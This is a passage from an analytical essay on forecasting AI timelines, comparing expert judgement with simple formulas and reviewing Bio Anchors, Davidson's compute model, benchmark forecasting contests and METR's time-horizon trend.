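Dawes then tested whether the judges' weights were any good. He and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas for each dataset, choosing the direction of each factor's effect in advance and the size of its weight at random. These formulas beat the judges in four rows and tied in the fifth. They also did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges had contributed little beyond knowing whether each factor raised or lowered the outcome.

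Equal weights did even better. Regression beat them only for the psychiatric patients, where there were about 78 cases per factor, compared with nine in the Illinois data.

Dawes found little sign that the averages hid a few excellent judges. Five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, but none of the students predicting grades did. In another study, 43 bank loan officers looked at the accounts of 60 firms and tried to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right for 80% of the firms, and nine of the officers did better than that.

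The admissions result is weaker than it looks. The committee had changed its rating scale, so the correlation of 0.19 for its ratings is based on only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings probably varied less than they would have across all applicants, and a narrower range of ratings lowers the correlation.

Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which information to look at but poor at combining it. The clearest example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

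### Forecasts of trends and events

Research on forecasting trends from past values has mostly compared simple formulas with complex ones. Spyros Makridakis, a specialist in forecasting, organised competitions in which entrants forecast later values of real series, mainly from business and economics. In the first (1982), with 1,001 series, and the third (2000), with 3,003, complex statistical methods did not reliably beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. In the second (1993), with 29 series, five forecasters could use their judgement and ask the companies that supplied data for background information, but this made little or no difference to their accuracy.

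Complex methods did better in later rounds. The fourth, in 2018, had 100,000 series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. It was nearly 10% more accurate than a plain average of three smoothing methods, but all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average. In the fifth, in 2020, teams forecast about 42,000 related series of Walmart sales. The winning machine learning method beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%, but more than 90% of teams failed to beat that benchmark. Complex methods can therefore outperform simple ones when they have thousands of related series to learn from and skilled people to build them. METR's chart of time horizons is a single short series, so it is closer to the conditions in which simple methods did well.

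Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reached a stronger conclusion in *Simple Versus Complex Forecasting* (2015). They call a method simple if forecast users can understand how it works. They reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons, and the overall evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased the error by 27% on average. The review came out before the fourth and fifth competitions, so it does not include the best results for machine learning.

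The main evidence on human experts in world affairs is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. The experts gave probabilities for events such as a change of government, or for whether a country's growth or debt would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared their forecasts with those from crude rules, such as predicting that the most recent change would continue. Even the best human forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for the crude extrapolation rules and 47% for more elaborate statistical models. Tetlock found no subject on which the experts clearly did better than crude extrapolation.

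### Where people matched or beat the models

The record in medicine is less favourable to formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same real patients. Each study tested the rule on a different population from the one used to develop it, a harder test than many early formulas faced. The review recorded how many patients each method cleared of the disease, and how many of the cleared patients turned out to have it.

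The rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons. In nine of those 36, the rule also cleared more patients, which spares people further tests. The rule missed a larger proportion of cases in eight comparisons and a smaller proportion in two, but in those two it also cleared fewer patients.

The differences often reflected how cautious each method was. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, a rule cleared 24% and missed the disease in 1.3% of those. The doctors cleared 67% and missed it in 3.0% of those. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. In another study of the same disease, with 1,038 patients, a different rule did worse than the doctors on both measures. It cleared 26% and missed the disease in 13% of those, while the doctors cleared 43% and missed it in 7.6%.

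Sanders and colleagues rate 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The researchers who applied the rule may have known the patient's true diagnosis, which would have helped the rule. But many doctors filled in a form listing the facts to collect, which may have improved their judgement. The form gave them part of the structure of a formula, so they were not relying purely on intuition.

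The design of the experiments may explain some of the conflict with the earlier results. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that many tests of clinical judgement may not reproduce clinicians' normal working conditions. He cites research showing that people judge well when a problem comes in a familiar form. The doctors in the 2015 review were examining patients, as they normally do, whereas Dawes's psychologists were reading questionnaire scores.

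COVID-19 let researchers compare people and models on a fast-growing quantity. In *Comparing Human and Model-Based Forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. They compared the combined human forecast with two epidemiological models and with an ensemble that combined the models other teams had submitted. The people were overconfident, but they forecast cases better than any of the alternatives. For forecasts two weeks ahead, their error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths.

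One plausible explanation is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can represent easily. Future cases depend on new restrictions and how people respond to them, and a person who reads the news may anticipate a change before it appears in the data. The study covered one winter in two countries, which is too narrow to establish how often people would have this advantage.

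### How far the results apply to AI timelines

Almost all of these studies involve tasks that repeat. Psychologists can diagnose 861 patients and count their mistakes, but the first full automation of coding is a single event, with no group of similar past events from which to calculate a rate. Recht's explanation of why formulas win therefore does not apply to the date itself. It is also less clear which factors matter than it was in Burgess's parole study, where experts could draw on many earlier prisoners to say which facts favoured success.

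Experts also lose feedback when a task does not repeat. The judges in Dawes's table did best by far with the ellipses, where they learned the right answer after every attempt. Doctors often find out within days or weeks whether a diagnosis was right. People forecasting distant AI milestones get far less feedback, so the medical studies are weak evidence for trusting intuition about AI timelines, even though they show that experienced people can match a formula.

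Dawes addressed an early version of this problem in 1979. Critics had objected that formulas were tested on short-term outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses, and that experts might do better on distant ones. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict. Since formulas were more accurate on short-term outcomes, experts could overtake them only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that.

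In AI forecasting, a person might improve on a formula with a constant doubling time by noticing a change of pace that the formula cannot follow. The forecasts of COVID-19 cases suggest that such adjustments can help over a few weeks. Tetlock's experts could also adjust, but over longer periods they did worse than crude extrapolation. His study is the closer match for AI timelines because its experts were forecasting what would happen in complicated societies, often years ahead. However, for many of his questions they could draw on similar past cases, such as earlier elections and earlier years of economic growth.

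The results for models of judges also apply only in part. When Lifland runs the AI Futures Model with his preferred numbers, the formula combines one expert's judgements, much as Dawes recommended. But Dawes's models did better because they applied one policy consistently across many cases, which helps much less when a forecaster has only one date to predict. A wrong doubling time also does more harm in a timeline model than crude weights do in a linear formula.

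The comparisons apply better to the steps on the way to the milestone than to the milestone itself. Forecasters can check a prediction of METR's time horizon next year, then make another for the following year. On that question, a simple extrapolation could plausibly match or beat an expert. For the date of full automation, the Hodgkin's study supports a more modest conclusion, that experts who cannot produce a reliable overall judgement may still supply useful inputs to a formula.

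## How long-range compute models have fared

Compute-based models, such as Cotra's, forecast that human-level AI will arrive in the year when developers can afford the computation needed to create it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says the approach treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Forecasters have used versions of it since the 1980s, so some of their inputs can now be compared with what happened, although there is no agreement that human-level AI has arrived.

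If the requirement stays fixed and affordable computation grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait in years is

t = log₁₀(C*/C₀) / log₁₀(g)

C* is the computation required, and C₀ is the computation developers can afford at the start. The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, and the denominator is the number covered each year. If C* is a million times C₀ and g is 10, the wait is six years.

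### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

Three early forecasters compared computers directly with the brain, basing their dates for human-level AI on how many operations the brain performs per second. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s.

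This method leaves out the computation needed for training. A computer as fast as the brain could not match human abilities without training, and training a modern AI model takes far more computation than running it for a second. Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed for training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, or AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra wrote the report, usually called Bio Anchors, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in his article *Biological Anchors* that the foundation wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive because its spending decisions depended on the answer.

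Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Her main calculation has four steps:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. A transformative AI would need about 10^16, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain.
2. By comparison with existing neural networks, an AI of that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 adjustable connections, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
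3. Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimated the number from a trend in existing networks, in which the amount of data grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the network's size.
4. Each example lasts as long as the AI must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. It is a property of the training, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do.

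The training cost is the product of the AI's speed, the length of an example and the number of examples. If feedback comes after 32 seconds, a total of 10^31 FLOP implies about 3 × 10^13 examples, since 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 is roughly 10^31. Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split this calculation into three versions. She then added three hypotheses based on other biological quantities, and gave each of the six a probability:

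| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many connections as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
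| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | not given | 10% |

The evolution estimate assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP over about 10^16 seconds.

Cotra ruled out compute requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10^27, because a company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough. This raised the median for the lifetime hypothesis to 10^28 FLOP. She also assumed that if none of the six hypotheses was right, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

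Hypotheses that require less compute than the medium horizon receive 35% of the weight, and those that require more, including "none of these", receive another 35%. The overall median is therefore close to the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly twelve orders of magnitude less.

Cotra turned the gap into a date by projecting three trends: spending on training, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. The AI Futures Project reports the resulting median as 2050, Epoch AI as 2052, and Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, as 2053.

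### Adding AI that does research

Davidson's 2023 model kept the idea of a training requirement and added AI that speeds up its own development. It divides work into tasks and estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to automate a given share of them. In Davidson's central case, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. As AI takes over research tasks, software and hardware improve faster. Investment also rises once companies see how much money AI could make.

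The model estimates when AI could automate all economic tasks, so its milestone differs somewhat from Cotra's. Its median is about 2040 in some accounts and 2043 in others. It assumes no delay between training an AI and deploying it, which probably makes its predicted transition too fast. It also assumes a fairly smooth relationship between effective compute and automation, although real progress might come in jumps.

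GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, gets its training requirement in a similar way and also includes research automation. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median inputs give a date of 2034. In a critical review published by Epoch AI, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he could not tell how the model handled the falling returns to software research as software approaches its limits, or whether it allowed AI to speed up the construction of chip factories. He thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people.

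### Where the forecast went wrong

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since. Scott Alexander relayed his results on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 and applied most of them to Bio Anchors. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but wrong mainly on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year when it was about 3-fold. They also left out the length of training runs, which had been increasing.

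The training-run length was an omission, while algorithmic progress was in the model with the wrong value. The formula gives a rough idea of how much each one mattered over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The two middle rows assume that run length explains all of the error that algorithmic progress does not:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As the forecasters assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
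| Run length added | 4.6-fold | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the assumed growth rate gives 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. Adding the missing factor alone would have removed about four years of the error, and correcting the existing one alone about nine. These add up to more than the ten-year difference because each correction moves the date less when growth is already fast.

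The figure of 3.6 may be a mistake, since the same article gives it as the measured growth in physical computation. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, covering the gap would take 30 years, which is closer to Cotra's actual median. Algorithmic progress is the largest single source of error with either figure, accounting for a little over half of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude, if the starting figure is 2.5 and about three-quarters if it is 3.6.

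Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model's performance had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow, well-defined test but not on a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved.

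That adjustment was in the wrong direction, but using 1.7 unchanged would have shortened the 22-year wait only to about 18 years. The larger problem was that the evidence came from matching a 2012 image classifier, which was an easy task by 2019. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and is slower on easy tasks because researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

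Bio Anchors also gave too little warning of how much this number mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Cotra had spread her uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of required computation but left the rate of progress towards it nearly fixed. Yet at 3.6-fold annual growth, cutting the requirement by a factor of 3,000, from the medium-horizon estimate to the short-horizon one, shortens the wait by only about six years. Shortening it by ten years would require a cut by a factor of about 300,000, and a threefold error in annual growth had the same effect.

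Leaving out research automation explains little of the miss so far, because AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by early 2026, according to Alexander. METR's later estimate from inside Anthropic suggests this has started to change.

### How much the corrected model proves

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this as evidence that the method was sound. Crox in fact made two changes. One was to raise the growth rates to match Epoch AI's data. The other was to lower the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The changes had these effects:

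| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for limits on spending and for other uncertainties, and reached an average of about 2030. The measured growth rates explain only part of the shift from 2040. The lower requirement depends on an estimate that Crox called hard to ground in data, with anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He made the estimate in 2025, when many people already expected human-level AI around 2030. The check is good evidence that the original growth rates were too low, but much weaker evidence that the model would have given the right date with better inputs.

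David Schneider-Joseph, who had advised Crox, found a different weakness in Bio Anchors. *Open Thread 422*, another post on Alexander's blog, quotes his comment. Cotra estimated how AI algorithms compared with the brain in 2020 by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and by considering the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph says these comparisons led her to put the algorithms about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. He objects that most of the comparisons had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have produced nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

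The model subtracts later algorithmic progress from a starting point that is supposed to describe 2020. If that starting point would have been the same in any year, the model can't reliably estimate how much progress was still needed. The main calculation in Bio Anchors uses a gap of one order of magnitude between the AI's speed and the brain's. Cotra notes that each order of magnitude in the AI's speed changes the training compute by about two orders of magnitude, since a faster network is also a larger one that needs more data. An error of one order of magnitude in the gap would therefore move the date by about three and a half years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or two years at 10.7-fold, and correcting the growth rates would not remove that error.

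### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked Bio Anchors, complaining that nobody understood the quantities well enough to estimate them. He also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that a new approach to AI could make the calculation irrelevant. People could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900, and steady gains in efficiency don't explain the change. Yudkowsky expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra forecast, whether deep learning succeeded early or something replaced it. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

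Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make about how developers would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out to him, but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If the median is treated as a rough latest date, he and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, and an arrival in the early 2030s would not refute the report. However, a limit in the 2050s does not help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045.

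Alexander argues in Cotra's defence that she got the hardest things right. AI has improved mainly through more computation and more efficient use of it, as she assumed, and the trends have been fairly smooth. In his view, the strange anchors had little effect on her forecast, because the extreme ones cancel out and using only the most plausible one gives nearly the same date. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date, but says that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has yet to appear.

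The critic who estimated the number of car dealerships rejects most of this, arguing that the presence of a calculation about nematodes should have cast doubt on the reasoning behind the report's other numbers. The critic compares the report to an economic forecast with a sensible central figure, a low end that depends on the Second Coming and a high end that depends on the arrival of aliens. A prime minister would not trust the economist who wrote such a forecast, the critic says, even if the extremes cancelled out. The comparison is deliberately exaggerated, but its point is fair. The extremes in Bio Anchors cancel because Cotra happened to put equal weight on each side of the medium-horizon estimate, and she described those weights as debatable and dependent on intuition.

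The critic also thinks the new approach has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. The critic estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Tenfold growth over the 29 months between those models is only about 2.6-fold a year, below the trend Epoch AI measured, yet GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4. Alexander accepts that the change was real but considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Another commenter added that long computation soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can take it. Bio Anchors omitted computation at the time of use, but nobody in the exchange measured how many years this omission shifted its forecast.

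The critic takes the result as proof that Cotra's long report was wrong and Yudkowsky's informal dialogue was right. Yudkowsky wrote that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report full of equations, and that its writer will sincerely reach a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. He retold the story of a retired engineer who marks a machine's faulty part with chalk and charges $500, with $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky thinks good forecasting depends on this kind of knowledge, which is mostly tacit and which equations and graphs cannot convey.

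His suspicion about the bureaucracy is hard to test. Alexander doubts it because almost nobody had studied algorithmic progress, so Cotra had little evidence to choose from. A sceptical reader of Alexander's article replied that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The 2020 model evidently had enough adjustable inputs to produce an earlier date if Cotra had expected one. But she warned openly about algorithmic progress, so she is unlikely to have been hiding a convenient choice there.

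The story assumes that the engineer is right, and the owner finds this out when the machine starts working. Yudkowsky's knowledge of AI has not had such a test. As Alexander describes it, Yudkowsky forecast that human-level AI would come before 2050 by either of two routes, and many different dates would make that correct. Crox could find the mistake in Cotra's report because Cotra had written down her growth rates. Nobody can check tacit knowledge for a similar mistake, although being checkable did not make the report's date more accurate.

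### Scoring a forecast before the milestone arrives

Most people agree that human-level AI has not arrived yet, so most of those who call Bio Anchors wrong are comparing it with newer forecasts. Alexander, for example, says that Crox's date of 2030 matches current expectations. Those expectations could also be wrong, and they are partly based on the same trends in computation, so their agreement with Crox's date does not independently confirm it.

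How well Bio Anchors performs will depend on when transformative AI arrives. Epoch AI summarises the report as giving an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with some values in its summaries interpolated. That puts 39% on the years from 2031 to 2050, more than on any of the other periods. Arrival in 2029 would count heavily against the model, while arrival in 2040 would be well within its range. Someone who thought in 2020 that transformative AI was slightly more likely than not to arrive by 2050 would have differed from Bio Anchors by only a few percentage points.

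Epoch AI's summary also allows a comparison between models and judgement. It covers forecasts available around the end of 2022, including these:

| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Model | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 1% | 25% | 2064 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Judgement | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
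| Metaculus | Judgement | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Cotra's own view | Judgement | 15% | 60% | 2040 |

Semi-informative priors, an earlier model by Davidson, relies mainly on how long people have tried to build human-level AI without success. The whole brain emulation model forecasts when a computer could simulate an entire human brain. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with good records on other questions. The forecasts use different definitions of the milestone.

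If human-level AI arrives by 2030, all four judgement-based forecasts will have done better than all three models. This would be evidence for using judgement, but not for ignoring models, since Cotra reached her new date by adjusting Bio Anchors and the other forecasters could take published models into account. The forecasters had also seen about two more years of AI progress than Cotra had when she wrote the report. Among the three models, Bio Anchors gave the highest probability of an early arrival, even though it greatly underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress.

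The older forecasts are harder to score fairly. The AI Futures Project considers the record of this method surprisingly good, and thinks the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg have held up well compared with what most people would have said at the time. But those three are well known partly because their dates now look plausible. Suppose 40 people in 2000 had each picked a random year from the following century. On average, two would have picked a year between 2028 and 2032, and people today might remember those two as unusually perceptive. A fair test would need a list of everyone who used the method, made before anyone knew which dates looked good. It would also have to include Moravec's failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010, which used the same method.

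## Trend lines and expert forecasts that can already be checked

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. They cover benchmark scores, METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue, usually a few months to three years ahead. Experts have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, and progress has also been faster than METR's long-run trend line.

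### Benchmark contests from 2021 and 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up an early test. In August 2021 he asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had $5,000 in prizes. The forecasters could use any method and typically combined trend extrapolation, comparison with similar cases and expert opinion.

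Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting images altered to fool it.

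Hypermind limited how wide a forecast distribution could be, which explains part of the failure. But Steinhardt had paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the 2026 score on MATH, and the 2022 score was already at the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The size of the miss was also partly luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

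The MATH benchmark had hardly any trend to extrapolate in 2021, because few systems had attempted it. One reader suggested looking instead at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks, and cited one where they rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A rule based on such cases might have beaten the forecasters, but the reader chose the example after seeing the result.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning. He looked at the overall trend and listed specific improvements, such as larger models, with a guess at how many points each would add. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Most of the improvements on his list happened, although he had forgotten that future models would also train on more data. The combined forecast on Metaculus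 did slightly better than his, while Hypermind missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, since he expected 74.2% just from combining two existing advances. His success is encouraging, but with only two questions it could be luck.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI:

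| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

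This comparison pools all the topics, however, and the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A rule of no change would have failed on all four AI outcomes. The forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The tournament therefore supports Tetlock's earlier finding that experts struggle to beat extrapolation, but it does not show that extrapolation would have beaten the forecasters on AI.

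### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks three years later. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
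| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI concludes from the written explanations that many forecasters reasoned that the test looked hard instead of extrapolating the trend in scores. They also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators. A plain extrapolation might have helped in this case.

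Revenue forecasts were too low partly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as they believed it had before. They also started from an outdated figure, because the $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, which would still have been far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

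Cotra came third in this survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she registered her forecast. She also reports that she predicted revenue of about $17 billion.

### Testing METR's trend line

Anyone can test METR's trend line by starting it at an old measurement and comparing it with a later one. METR's data for 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of 207 days, and the longest horizon in February 2025 was about 60 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. That is enough time for 346/207, or 1.67, doublings, so the line gives

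60 minutes × 2^1.67 ≈ 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, which the trend line would not have reached until March 2027. Even the bottom of the later measurement's confidence interval was 5.3 hours, so noise in that measurement does not explain the miss.

Part of the gap could come from a change in METR's method between the two measurements. But the line was already too slow under the old method, which measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2.5 hours on the line.

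Choosing a different doubling time changes the forecast for February 2026 as follows:

| Period that supplies the pace | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.7 hours |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 5.9 hours |
| Recent growth, as estimated in early 2026 | 110 days | 8.9 hours |

A forecaster in February 2025 could have used only the first two rows, and both predictions were much too low. The other two rows use data from the period they are supposed to predict. A doubling time of 96 days fits perfectly, but anyone can find a perfect fit once the result is known, so the fit is not evidence that extrapolation works.

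The test also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the horizon should have grown faster before 2025, while AI was crossing that range, than afterwards. It grew faster afterwards, so his finding cannot explain why the old trend line fell behind.

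### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how an expert can adjust this trend. The trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and on 14 January 2026 she predicted a median of 24, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. She stayed even closer to the trend for Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines 37 benchmarks. The best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169. She predicted revenue of $110 billion, 3.6 times the 2025 figure, which was slower growth than the year before.

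Cotra revised her horizon forecast within weeks. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast of 24 hours for December was far too low. She put more weight on the individual tasks than on the noisy 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

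She also had a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards. Most month-long projects don't need one person to hold everything in mind for a month, and a team can usually divide them into shorter pieces. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects, though she doubted this would fully work.

The Information's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about one working week (40 hours), suggests that she may have overcorrected. If the record is still 40 hours on 31 December, her January median will have been too low by about three-quarters of a doubling, and her revised guess too high by at least one and a third doublings. Her January adjustment to the trend's forecast was in the right direction but too small.

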